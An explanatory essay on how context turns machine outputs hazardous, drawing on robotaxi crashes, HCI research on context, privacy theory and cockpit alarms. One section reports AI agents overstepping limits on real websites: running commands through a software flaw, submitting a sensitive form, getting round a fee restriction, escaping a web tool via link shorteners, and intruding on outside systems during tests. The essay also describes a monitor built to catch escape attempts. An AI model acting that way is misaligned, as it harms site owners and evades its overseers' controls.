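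A second standard, ISO 21448, fills part of the gap. It covers the "safety of the intended functionality", meaning the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies. An insufficiency may be an omission from the specification, such as the lack of any rule for articulated buses, or a technical limit, such as a sensor's inability to detect objects round a corner. This closely matches the definition of a contextual hazard, because either kind of insufficiency can go unnoticed for years until a particular circumstance, the triggering condition, turns it into hazardous behaviour.

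The current edition, which ISO (2022) published, sorts scenarios into four areas according to whether developers know about them and whether they are hazardous.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Engineers confirm that the vehicle handles them | Engineers change the design or restrict its use |
| **Unknown** | Nobody needs to act, but nobody can count on them either | Engineers search for them in simulation and on the road |

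The aim is to reduce hazardous scenarios, especially unknown ones, until the remaining risk is acceptable. Once an unknown hazardous scenario is found, somebody can fix it, but nobody can tell how many remain undiscovered. Koopman and Widen observe that the standard allows for gaps in specifications but still rests on the assumption that developers can make them complete enough before release. STPA's context tables have the same weakness.

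### Stating the limits

Developers cannot check every scenario, so they limit the ones they are responsible for. An operational design domain (ODD) is the stated set of conditions in which an automated system is designed to work. In *The Safety of Autonomy*, McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues (2024) use the term "operational domain model" so that the idea also covers ships, drones and robots. They add a "safe operating concept", which describes how the machine enters and leaves those conditions and how it stays safe within them, including in a sudden rainstorm or after a loss of communications.

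Matt Osborne and Richard Hawkins, two of that paper's contributors, also use the term "context of safe operation" for the conditions in which an autonomous machine can do its job safely. An ODD describes what the designers intend, whereas a description of the context of safe operation must match what the machine can actually do. McDermid and colleagues therefore want developers to produce evidence that the model includes every element of the surroundings that could affect safety.

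Traditionally, a person kept the machine within its limits, such as a pilot who stays on the ground in a storm. Koopman and Widen argue that an autonomous vehicle must do this itself, by refusing trips that would take it outside its ODD and by responding acceptably when conditions suddenly push it outside. For example, a car whose ODD excludes fog still needs to respond acceptably if fog comes down while it is crossing a bridge.

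### Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo running experimental software from Uber's self-driving division, with an employee behind the wheel to take over if needed. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), records what the software did in the last ten seconds before the crash.

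Uber allowed its test car to drive itself only on routes the company had mapped, at up to 45 mph, and not on highways, in heavy rain or on accumulated snow. The software would not engage off the route, while the operator was responsible for following the weather limits. At the time of the crash, the car was inside its operational design domain (ODD) because it was on its route, on a dry and lit road, and within Uber's speed limit.

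The limits covered roads and weather but not the behaviour of people. The software's design did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. It assigned likely goals to the objects it identified, such as following the lane for a car, but assigned none to a pedestrian far from a crosswalk. When it reclassified an object, it discarded the record of where the object had been.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
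|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between next lane and not moving |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Not moving, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) detected the woman early enough for the car to stop. It was about 74 metres away 3.9 seconds before impact, and a simple calculation shows it could have stopped in roughly 42 metres within Uber's braking limits. But as she walked steadily across the road, the software repeatedly treated her as a new object with no history. In STPA's terms, its process model included the right variable but repeatedly gave it the wrong value.

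The software registered an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber was worried about false alarms and unnecessary hard braking, so it had designed the software to hold off braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. The software did not warn the operator when that second began. By the time it ended, even the maximum braking that Uber allowed could not prevent a collision, so the software planned only a gradual slowdown. The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's software was driving.

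Waiting a second before braking may be sensible when the object ahead is a plastic bag. The delay was also defensible in theory, because the plan relied on an attentive operator, who the NTSB found would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The actual operator had been looking down towards her phone for most of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors, along with the pedestrian's crossing and Arizona's weak supervision of testing.

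The Tempe crash should not be classed as an unknown scenario, because drivers know that people cross roads away from crossings every day. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changed, and to brake as hard as allowed even when braking could only soften the impact.

### San Francisco, 2023

The crash that ended Cruise's driverless service in San Francisco was much stranger. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, commissioned the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine how it had dealt with regulators after the crash, and published the report (Cruise, 2024). The lawyers did not assess vehicle safety, but a technical analysis by the consultancy Exponent accompanied their report. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) combined the two documents into one sequence of events. He advises readers to assume that both present Cruise as favorably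 as possible.

On 2 October 2023, a robotaxi and a Nissan with a human driver set off side by side at a green light. A woman crossing against the pedestrian signal passed in front of the robotaxi, then stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her and threw her into the path of the robotaxi, which was travelling at about 19 mph. The robotaxi braked at the last moment, struck her, ran over her and stopped.

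The car then started moving again a twentieth of a second later. The software had registered a collision from the side, and Cruise had designed the car to pull over out of traffic after such a collision. The woman was underneath, and the car dragged her about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph, until her body made a wheel slip and the software responded by stopping the car. Without the slip, it might have gone on for as much as 100 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

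Pulling over is good practice after a scraped door. The industry calls the resulting state a "minimal risk condition", but Koopman points out that the term suggests more safety than its definition requires, which is only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. Carrier Management (2024) reported that a car that had hit a woman continued driving because of errors about where she was, which part of the car had hit her, and where the car itself was. All three are facts about the context, and correctly locating the woman would have been enough to keep the car still.

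Exponent found no failure of hardware or software. Cruise said in its recall filing, published by the US road safety regulator NHTSA, that the collision detection subsystem may make a car pull over when it should stay where it is. The recall covered 950 vehicles. According to a later NHTSA document, Cruise said the car would have remained stationary with the new software.

Quinn Emanuel and Cruise's staff stressed that none of this would have happened if the Nissan's driver had not hit the woman first. That is true, but Koopman finds several earlier points when the robotaxi could have done better. It sped up while she was in its lane because the software predicted that she would be gone in time. Almost five seconds before the impact, its predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan were consistent with a collision, but the software did not account for collisions between other road users.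 The robotaxi could still have avoided her by braking when she entered its lane, 0.78 seconds before contact.

Members of Cruise's staff called the scenario "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical", which is fair as a description of the whole sequence, since nobody would have listed it in advance. But developers can cover many scenarios that nobody has imagined by choosing the right variable to check. Cruise's engineers could have required the car to rule out that somebody was underneath it before moving after any collision with a person, and they would not have needed to foresee the Nissan to do so.

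Cruise had some reason to want its cars out of the way. Stranded robotaxis had blocked streets in San Francisco, and Koopman and Widen cite 74 fire department reports of robotaxis interfering with its work. A stopped car can therefore also be hazardous if it blocks a fire engine. Koopman would still have the car wait briefly for a remote operator after a collision. He is surely right, because staff in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds, and blocking a lane for that long does very little harm.

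### School buses, 2025 and 2026

Some contexts depend on law and custom as much as on physical surroundings. Drivers routinely pass stopped city buses, but American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with flashing red lights, because children may be about to cross. Robotaxis from Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, have repeatedly driven past such buses, sometimes after slowing or stopping. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), the school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations. In one, the car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing.

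Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles in December 2025 for a software update that it had finished installing in November. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into whether the update had worked, because most of the incidents the agency had identified came after the update. The query covers 2,895 vehicles.

Most of the Waymo school bus incidents that NHTSA counted came after the software fix, but this is weaker evidence against the fix than it seems. The period after the update was about a year long, and NHTSA has not published a total or the number of miles driven, so outsiders can't tell whether the rate went up or down. Bot Mutiny, in *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), reports Waymo's statement that it has had no citations since March, and rightly notes that a query is not a finding. By December 2025 Waymo, the regulator and two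 school districts all knew about the problem with school buses, yet some cars still went past them. The incidents therefore show that moving a scenario into the "known" row of ISO 21448's table is not enough to make it safe.

### Software agents on real websites

An AI agent that works through a web browser has no road or weather, but the effect of its actions depends just as much on where they land. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which the company's model, Claude, did things on real websites that it should not have done. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic sorts the cases into four groups:

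- Claude ran commands on a server by means of a basic software flaw.
- It submitted a sensitive form on a real site.
- It got round a restriction on data that required a token or a fee.
- It used link-shortening services to escape the limits of its own web tool.

The form is the clearest contextual hazard of the four. Filling in a form and pressing "submit" is a successful test on a mock website, but on a real one somebody receives it. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that one Claude model sent a police department a tip about a homicide, in which it said it remembered seeing somebody who matched the description. Working round a fee, by contrast, would be objectionable on nearly any site whose owner had not agreed to it, so blaming the setting would excuse the model too much.

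Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal, and less serious than four earlier incidents in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the instructions for those tests described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the model to the open internet. The purpose of such a test is to break into a system, but doing so is an intrusion if the system belongs to somebody else. People had given Claude a wrong description of its surroundings, whereas the car in San Francisco had misjudged its surroundings itself.

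Anthropic's first remedy amounts to a tighter operational design domain (ODD). Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that the company cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. This sets a firm boundary for tests, but a test without the web cannot show how an agent behaves on it. The restriction also does nothing for customers who use agents to book flights or file forms, because those tasks require the open web.

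### Can anyone bound an open world?

McDermid and colleagues mention a long-standing example of an autonomous system, the Docklands Light Railway in London. Its driverless trains have a good safety record because barriers keep people off the tracks and signals control the other trains. The railway's builders changed its surroundings to fit the ODD. Nobody can do that for a city street, where the things that might happen can't all be listed.

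Koopman and Widen regard this open world as a main reason why existing definitions of safety are no longer enough. If they are right, the claim that a robotaxi is "safe within its ODD" is incomplete, because an ODD lists conditions and any list leaves things out. The Tempe crash supports their view. But the strict version of the objection would also rule out human drivers, who are licensed even though they too work from an incomplete list. Developers have three replies, which work better together than alone.

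One way to keep an autonomous machine within its operating limits is to monitor it and its surroundings while it works. Uber's software continuously checked the car's position against its map, successfully as far as anyone knows. Anthropic has built a classifier that checks its agents' activity for attempts to break out of a test environment and for unexpected internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says the classifier blocks such actions before they take effect, ends the task and alerts a person. This improves on reviewing a session only after it has ended.

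However, a monitor can only check what it can detect. In San Francisco, a side camera had the woman's feet and lower legs in view throughout, but the software did not classify them as part of a person. Anthropic's first scan for past incidents covered about 141,000 transcripts of security tests and missed a set that also had internet access. A wider scan started with roughly 481 million transcripts, selected 9.2 million for closer review, and found the same four incidents. It is reassuring that no others of similar severity turned up, but the company needed a very large search to check its initial assumption that the tests were sealed.

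When a machine leaves the conditions it was designed for, it can use a fallback manoeuvre, a simple action meant to be safe enough in any such situation. McDermid and colleagues devote a phase of their process to operation outside the intended domain, because they think it unrealistic to assume that a machine will always stay inside. For a car, the usual fallback is to stop or pull over. Cruise's crash showed that pulling over can injure somebody, and stopping can also cause harm in some settings. Koopman and Widen describe a concert crowd that overloaded the mobile phone network and left a group of robotaxis stranded on a street away from the event. One stopped car is a nuisance, but if an earthquake cut off a whole city's network, hundreds might stop at once on the streets that ambulances need.

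A fallback is also an output, so it needs its own context table. Stopping is generally a safer fallback for software agents. An agent that stops while filling in a form usually leaves things as they were, although one that stops halfway through moving a company's files may not.

The remaining approach is to expand in stages. A developer starts with a few streets, good weather and a person in the driver's seat, then relaxes one limit at a time as evidence accumulates. This lets the developer discover unknown scenarios while few people are exposed to them, but it works only if the developer is willing to wait. Koopman thinks Cruise removed its safety drivers too early, and that its many earlier incidents with emergency services were ample warning. A safety driver would probably have noticed that the car had run someone over.

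Another problem with staged expansion is that larger fleets meet rare situations more often. Suppose a single car would meet some odd situation once in ten years. A fleet of 3,000 cars would meet it about 300 times a year, and a fleet of 20,000 about 2,000 times. Cruise's chief executive called the crash an "extremely rare event", but an event that is rare for one car may be routine for a large company. ISO 26262's exposure scale can miss how often a fleet meets a situation because it describes a single vehicle's life.

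The same arithmetic limits what a successful early stage can prove. If a fleet drives n miles without a fatal crash, we can be 95 per cent confident only that its true rate of fatal crashes is below about 3/n per mile. American drivers have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles, so a fleet would need to drive around 300 million miles without one to show that it does at least as well. Those miles count fully only if the roads, weather and software stay much the same. When the fleet enters a new city or its software is updated, the developer has to argue how much of the old evidence still applies.

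## How human–computer interaction came to study the setting of use

The operating limits of a robotaxi mostly describe roads, weather and traffic. Researchers in human–computer interaction began studying context by asking instead what a person using a machine is trying to do, and how much of that the machine can detect. One of their most influential studies concerned an office photocopier.

### What a photocopier could detect

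Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, began with complaints that a large copier was "too complicated", which puzzled its designers. She watched new users in real offices for about 20 hours and was as confused as they were, so she decided she needed video. Her report, *Plans and Situated Actions* (Suchman, 1985), became a book in 1987. It describes first-time users of the same copier, to which Xerox had added an "expert help system" that was supposed to explain the machine as they used it. Suchman chose tasks she knew caused trouble and let people attempt them without stepping in. Some worked in pairs, which was useful because they had to tell each other what they thought was happening.

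The help system first asked users about their original documents and the copies they wanted. It used the answers to select a plan, then displayed the instructions one step at a time. Sensors detected a few changes, such as a closed cover or paper in the document handler. After each change, the software checked the plan backwards from the last step to find which condition was still missing, then displayed the instruction for it.

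Suchman arranged her transcripts in four columns to compare the users' actions with the few that the machine detected. The table below condenses one case, in which two people wanted four copies of a document with several loose pages.

| What the users did | What the machine detected | What the machine did | The design's rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put only the first page in the document handler | Paper in the handler | Displayed the instruction to press Start | The originals are loaded |
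| Pressed Start, then wondered aloud if it had made four copies of the first page | Start pressed | Made four copies and reported them done | The job is complete |
| Took out the first page and put in the second | Paper removed, then paper in the handler | Displayed the instruction to remove the original | The handler must be empty before the job can end |

The users believed they had just removed the original, so they waited for the machine, but it would do nothing until they took out the second page. The display had shown an instruction to load all the pages at once, but older copiers took one page at a time, and there is no sign that the users read the instruction. Suchman calls this a "garden path" because the users didn't notice the mistake when they made it, and it was hard to trace afterwards.

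In another case, which she calls a "false alarm", nobody had made a mistake. Two people wanted five copies of a bound document, and the copier first had to make a single loose master copy. They saw one copy come out, concluded that something had gone wrong and stopped. The display went on to the next step, because no sensor could register that they had expected five.

The backward search could also help users in one attempt and mislead them in the next. When two users restarted a job to reduce the page size, the software detected that the cover was already shut and skipped to the instruction to press Start. They later tried again with the master copy already made but the job description unchanged, and the software displayed instructions to prepare the bound document again. It followed the same rules both times and had no record of what the users had already done.

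In STPA's terms, the copier's process model lacked some variables, and an engineer would add them. Suchman expected this reply, and in a footnote she accepts that software could test whether there was more than one page. But she had recognised the mistake from what the user said, and such a test replaces that understanding only in cases somebody has foreseen. An AI assistant with a microphone could now pick up the user's remark, which narrows the gap she found. It would help less with a user who worked alone and said nothing.

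Suchman argued more broadly against the view, common in cognitive science at the time, that a plan in a person's head directs what the person does. She regards plans as necessarily vague, because people can't foresee the circumstances in which they will act. They use plans to prepare for action and to explain it afterwards, but work out the details as they act. Her 1987 book compares a plan to a map, which nobody thinks controls the traveller's movements (quoted in *Planmessighet og hverdagsliv*, Svein's 2023 course notes from Oslo).

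The videos are good evidence that this plan was a poor guide to what users were doing, but not that every plan would be. Suchman studied one machine and deliberately picked difficult tasks, so the videos can't be used to estimate how often people got stuck. Her general claim about human action rests mainly on other research, especially studies of how people repair misunderstandings in conversation.

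### Usability as an outcome

An international standard now includes a milder version of the same idea. ISO's *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2018) defines usability as the extent to which specified users can achieve specified goals "with effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction in a specified context of use". The context of use is the combination of users, goals and tasks, resources and environment. The environment includes social, cultural and organisational conditions as well as physical and technical ones.

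Usability is therefore "not an attribute of a product", although a product's attributes can contribute to it. Xerox's copier might have been usable for a print-room clerk who ran it every day. Leveson makes much the same point about the safety of a valve. ISO also prefers "use error" to "user error", to avoid implying that the user is to blame, and notes that such errors can come from a mismatch between the user, the interface, the task and the surroundings. The error with the page in the document handler fits this description.

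The definition refers to "specified" users, goals and settings, so it relies on someone being able to describe all three well enough to be useful. Two computer scientists disagreed about what such a description could capture.

### Information or activity?

Around 2000, researchers were moving computers from desks into phones, rooms and everyday objects, and they wanted software that adapted to its surroundings. Earlier papers had defined context by listing examples, such as location and nearby people. In *Understanding and Using Context*, Dey (2001) rejected these lists because which aspects of a situation matter changes from one situation to another. Dey instead defined context as any information that can characterise the situation of an "entity", meaning a person, place or object relevant to the interaction between a user and an application.

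Dey applies the definition to an electronic guide for an indoor tour. He counts the presence of other people as context because a visitor in a group may want to see what interests the group. He excludes the weather because it does not affect an application used indoors. The software can then sense and store the information that counts as context. In Dey's Context Toolkit, "widgets" each collect one kind of information, "interpreters" combine several kinds (for instance, to infer that a meeting is taking place in a conference room), and "aggregators" gather all the information about one person or place.

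In *What We Talk About When We Talk About Context*, Dourish (2004) argues that this kind of work borrowed Suchman's conclusions but missed her point. He rejects the four assumptions he finds behind the work.

| | Context as information | Context as something people produce |
|---|---|---|
| **What it is** | Facts that software can store | A relation: a thing matters, or doesn't, to a particular activity |
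| **Where it ends** | Designers can decide in advance | The boundary moves as the activity goes on |
| **How stable it is** | The same features matter every time | It differs from one occasion to the next |
| **How it relates to activity** | It surrounds the activity | It arises from the activity |

Dourish gives the example of two people talking about a book. Their location is only background until one of them says the place is too public and they should move. It then becomes the topic, although no sensor would have detected a change in the room.

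Dey and Dourish are closer than the table suggests. Dey's definition already requires relevance to an interaction, and Dey agrees that no list fits all situations. But for Dey, mainly the designer decides what is relevant, before anyone uses the system, whereas for Dourish the people involved decide as they go along. The tour guide example shows the risk in Dey's approach, since a visitor indoors might well care about rain if they want to extend the tour until it stops.

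### A message read aloud

Suppose a kitchen speaker reads out a friend's message: "Don't tell Sam about Saturday." This is harmless if the user is alone, but it spoils a surprise party if Sam is in the kitchen.

A designer who followed Dey would have the speaker detect whether other people are present and read messages aloud only when the user is alone. That rule would prevent most embarrassment, but it would also silence the speaker when the only guest is Ana, who is organising the party. The designer could add a variable for who is present, but Sam's presence matters only because of this message, and on any other evening Sam could hear everything. This supports Dourish's claim that context is a relation. That is less of an obstacle for designers than it was in 2004, because a language model can compare a message with the names of the people in the room without a designer having to list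 Sam in advance.

Whether a speaker should read out a clinic's message with test results is harder to determine. A friend may have dropped in by chance, or the user may have asked the friend to come so they could hear the news together. The room, the people and the message are the same in both cases. The difference lies in what the two friends have said to each other or understood without saying. Dey's toolkit keeps a history of what it senses, so a speaker that recorded their conversations might find what they had said, but the recording would not contain an unspoken understanding.

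The speaker could avoid the problem by asking before it reads anything aloud when other people are present, or by sending the text to the user's phone. Neither requires a list of contexts. Both are less convenient for a user who is blind or has dough on both hands. Even the question "Shall I read you a private message?" might make Sam curious.

Along these lines, Dourish proposes that systems show more of their own state so that people can judge what to do. In network security, for example, he thinks users need to know whether a connection is secure enough for the task at hand. Similarly, the speaker could signal that it is about to read a message from the clinic and leave a moment to stop it. Dourish deliberately offers examples rather than step-by-step guidelines, which makes his approach harder to apply than Dey's. Kirsh (2001), in *The Context of Work*, is more hopeful about a theory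 of context. Kirsh counts people's mental states, social relations and local work culture as parts of context, and says that context-aware computing needs an account of how they interact, which nobody yet has.

### The norms of a setting

An overheard diagnosis fits awkwardly into ISO's definition of harm from use, which covers health, safety, finances and the environment but not privacy. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum supplies what is missing. Nissenbaum (2004), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, argues that people protect privacy when information flows in keeping with the norms of the setting it belongs to. Whether the information is secret matters less. In the theory's later form, a flow has five parts:

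flow = (sender, recipient, subject, type of information, terms on which it passes)

When the clinic sends a patient their results in confidence, it follows the norms of medicine. If the speaker reads those results to a visitor, the sender, subject and words are the same, but the recipient is different and the confidence is broken. Whether information is appropriate to share also depends on the setting. As Zimmer (2005) explains in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)*, it is appropriate to tell a doctor about one's physical condition, but not one's salary. Norms of appropriateness govern what people may reveal in a setting, and norms of distribution govern where that information may go afterwards.

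The theory gives designers a short list of things to check in any flow of information, which neither Dey nor Dourish provides. It works because norms usually last longer than a single conversation. In a summary for Ars Electronica, Nissenbaum points to the confidentiality rules of doctors and lawyers, which a designer can look up. Dourish would probably object that a rule exists only because people keep choosing to follow it, and that friends in a kitchen can suspend one with a nod. That is true, but a smart speaker that followed the usual norm unless told otherwise would do much better than one with no norms.

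The theory of contextual integrity has gaps. Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, notes that bare GPS coordinates can escape the theory's norms because they appear to have no meaning. This is a problem for context-aware machines, which collect a lot of such data. For example, a smart speaker has to monitor someone to find out whether they are in the kitchen, and that person may never have agreed to it. *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, a critical article, reports that scientists who discuss the theory understand it to varying degrees but never dissent from it. Their agreement is weaker support for the theory than it seems, since some of them may be agreeing with different theories.

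### Models that move between settings

Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, apply a similar argument to machine learning. They describe five "traps" for people who try to make algorithms fair without considering the society around them. One is the portability trap, which is using a model designed for one social setting in another, where it may mislead or do harm. Programmers are especially prone to it because they learn to value reusable code. Selbst and colleagues draw on studies of a French development project whose light bulbs and generators were meant to meet local needs but failed in West Africa.

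Part of the problem is that a model's warnings are less often right where the outcome it predicts is rarer. A model that predicts which defendants will miss their court date might flag 80 per cent of those who will and wrongly flag 10 per cent of those who won't. In a city where 200 of every 1,000 defendants miss court, it flags 160 of them and 80 others, so two-thirds of its warnings are right. In a city where only 50 in 1,000 do, it flags 40 of them and 95 others, so fewer than a third are right. This assumes that the model's error rates are the same in both cities, which is optimistic.

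The other part of the trap is ignoring what people do with the warning. One court might text flagged defendants a reminder, while another might hold them in jail. Weerts points out in *Science and Technology Studies*, an online textbook chapter, that the consequences come from the judge's decision, not the model's prediction, so nobody can assess fairness from the output alone. Selbst and colleagues recommend defining the system to include the people as well as the software. Leveson gives much the same advice about chemical plants and the towns beside them.

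The warning is sound, but a model may still work well in a new setting. The court that sends text messages could probably borrow the other city's model at little risk, because a wrong flag does a defendant almost no harm, but the court that jails people would need evidence from its own cases.

### Whether a list can be enough

If Dourish is right, no list of contexts is complete. That would apply to Thomas's context tables and operational design domains as much as to a list of contexts for a kitchen speaker.

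Engineers largely accept this. ISO's *Systems and software engineering* (2026), a draft standard on how to describe a context of use, says there is "always some uncertainty" about which characteristics will matter. It leaves the length of the description to judgement and warns against including too much as well as too little. For instance, a team need not mention electric power where it is usually available. The standard also calls for the description to be an "evolving repository" of information, but it expects the description to grow during design, whereas Dourish is mostly concerned with what people do with a product after they get it. Dey comes closer to Dourish's view, admitting that designers "will obviously not think of everything" and suggesting that users adapt the software themselves.

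Engineers reply, more convincingly, that a safety analysis does not need a full description of any situation. Each row of Thomas's table for the train doors covers an unlimited number of situations that share three values. Opening the doors at full speed is hazardous whether the train is carrying commuters, a wedding party or only people who don't speak the local language. The analysis depends on choosing the right variables, as it did for Cruise's robotaxi.

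The dispute is therefore about whether anybody can choose the variables in advance, and the answer depends on the harm. A door can crush an arm whatever the passengers think is happening, and the conditions that matter are mostly physical and fairly stable. Embarrassment, betrayal and unfair treatment depend partly on how people understand their situation, so the relevant conditions can change during a conversation. Dourish's argument is strong for these harms and much weaker for physical ones. It still has some force for physical harms, because accidents often depend on what somebody believed. The pilots in Moscow, for example, added engine power because they believed the reversers were open.

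Dey's approach works when a few measurable conditions separate safe from unsafe, even if his definition of context cannot tell a designer which conditions those are. Dourish is also right that designers cannot fix the boundaries of context in advance, but an incomplete list of conditions can still be useful. For a kitchen speaker that reads messages aloud, a designer can set a cautious default and give the user an easy way to override it. The default has to be tolerable, because people who must approve every message before hearing it will probably turn the prompt off, and the speaker will then read results from a clinic to whoever is in the room.

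## How displays, alarms and trust change what an output does

Many outputs have no effect until a person responds to them. The same number in a cockpit, alarm on a hospital ward or suggested diagnosis may help one person and endanger another, depending on what they believe the machine is doing, how many false alarms they have heard and how much they trust it.

### The same digits in two modes

On the evening of 20 January 1992, an Airbus A320 of the French airline Air Inter hit a mountain on its approach to Strasbourg, and 87 of the 96 people on board died. The crew had planned a different approach but changed it when the controller warned of a delay. The captain then briefed a 3.3-degree descent. The aircraft descended at 3,300 feet a minute, about four times as fast as the briefed descent.

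The autopilot let pilots specify a descent either as an angle or as a vertical speed. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, explains in *Airbus A320-111* that pilots switched between the two modes with a button. They set both values with the same control and read them in the same window. The window showed vertical speed in feet a minute without the last two zeros. The angles and rates below assume a speed of 140 knots.

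| Mode | Digits in the window | Angle of descent | Rate of descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight path angle | -3.3 | 3.3 degrees | About 800 feet a minute |
| Vertical speed | -33 | About 13 degrees | 3,300 feet a minute |

A mode error occurs when someone does what would be right in one mode while the machine is in another. If that happened here, the autopilot executed its command and the window displayed it accurately, but the pilots misunderstood both.

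The French commission of investigation never proved this. It considered it "quite probable" that the crew had confused the modes or set the wrong value, and "very improbable" that the control unit had malfunctioned. The Aviation Safety Network's online database entry, *Accident Airbus A320-111 F-GGED, Monday 20 January 1992*, presents the mode error as fact, which goes further than the evidence.

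The crew had several chances to notice. A label near the digits showed the mode, and only the angle had a decimal point. About 30 seconds into the descent, the captain remarked that they needed to watch it. About 15 seconds later, an automatic voice announced that the ground was 200 feet below, but by then it was too late. The original French report, BEA's *Accident survenu le 20 janvier 1992 près du Mont Sainte-Odile*, lists 8,806 flight hours for the captain, only 162 of them on the A320. The two pilots had never flown together. They hardly communicated and skipped several required callouts.

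Both pilots were concentrating on lining up with the runway. In its 1993 *Recommendations Relating to the Ergonomics of the Aircraft-Crew Interface*, the Commission of Investigation suggested that the screens encouraged this. They showed the aircraft's position on a map but had no comparable picture of its height above the terrain. The commission asked for an unambiguous display, and in later versions a pilot who chose the wrong mode would see "-3300" instead of "-33".

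### When most alarms are false

A ground-proximity warning system might have alerted the crew in time. Air Inter had begun buying the equipment for its A320s by 1992 but had not installed it. In French trials in the 1970s, early versions had often sounded when the aircraft was in no danger. The French government concluded that the system improved safety less than American studies had found, and did not make it compulsory.

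American airlines fitted the warnings despite the early false alarms. According to the FAA, US airliners flew into terrain under full control an average of 2.8 times a year in the five years before 1975, and never more than twice a year between then and 1989. The drop came just as airlines installed the equipment, though other improvements may have contributed. American controllers also changed the setting in which the equipment worked, by adapting their procedures so that normal approaches would set off fewer warnings.

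Like the warnings about defendants in a city where few miss court, alarms for rare dangers are often false even when the detector is good. Suppose an alarm has a sensitivity of 90 per cent, so it sounds in 90 per cent of real cases, and a specificity of 95 per cent, so it stays silent in 95 per cent of the others. The share of its alarms that are true also depends on the base rate, which is how common real cases are:

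share of alarms that are true = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

The table applies the same alarm to 100,000 cases in two settings.

| | 10% of cases are real | 0.1% of cases are real |
|---|---|---|
| Real cases | 10,000 | 100 |
| True alarms | 9,000 | 90 |
| False alarms | 4,500 | 4,995 |
| Share of alarms that are true | 67% | 2% |
| Real cases the alarm misses | 1,000 | 10 |
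| Chance that a silence is wrong | 1 in 87 | 1 in 9,500 |

Better engineering can't easily make up for such a large difference in base rates. For two-thirds of alarms to be true in the second setting, the detector's false alarm rate would have to fall from 5 per cent to about 0.045 per cent, a hundredfold reduction.

People who hear mostly false alarms respond more slowly or stop responding, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. This can be rational. If checking an alarm always prevents the harm, checking is worthwhile in the first setting when the harm is at least 1.5 times as great as the burden of the check. In the second setting, the harm has to be more than 56 times as great. A possible cardiac arrest is easily serious enough to justify a check even then, but a nurse with several patients may not have time for every check that is justified.

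*Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems*, a study of patient monitors, cites research in which between 86 and 99.5 per cent of alarms were false. Intensive care nurses had to deal with 150 to 400 alarms per patient per day. Spending one minute on each would take two and a half to nearly seven hours. Some nurses ignored alarms or switched them off, and US health authorities have attributed deaths to the resulting "alarm fatigue". A monitor may make the same sound on a nurse's first day and a year later, but the sound has a different effect by then, partly because of the monitor's earlier alarms.

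Designers can reduce false alarms by making the detector less sensitive, but it will then miss more real cases. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (2007), Wickens and Colcombe tested this trade-off on student pilots. The students used a joystick to keep a cursor on target while they watched a small display for aircraft that would pass too close. They were helped by an alert that classified 60 of every 80 aircraft correctly. Its 20 errors were ten misses and ten false alarms in one experiment, and four misses and 16 false alarms in another.

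When the alert gave more false alarms, the students complied with it less. But they identified conflicts more accurately and did better on the joystick task, probably because they could trust that there was no conflict when the alert was silent and didn't need to keep watching the traffic. Wickens and Colcombe concluded that some extra false alarms are worth accepting to avoid misses.

That conclusion may not hold for rare events. More than half the aircraft in the experiments were on a conflicting course, so even the more sensitive alert was right 42 times out of 58, or 72 per cent. That is close to the figure in the first column of the table and far from the one in the second. The cry-wolf effect also varies in strength. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, a set of experiments on warnings in cars, cites simulator studies in which drivers complied about equally often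 with systems that had quite different false alarm rates.

### Too much reliance and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation despite contrary evidence, or to miss what the automation did not flag. In 1997 the human-factors researchers Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley used the broader terms "misuse" for relying on automation too much and "disuse" for neglecting automation that would help. They traced disuse mainly to false alarms, which designers often cause by ignoring the base rate. Nurses who switch off a monitor and an airline that doesn't install a warning system are both examples of disuse.

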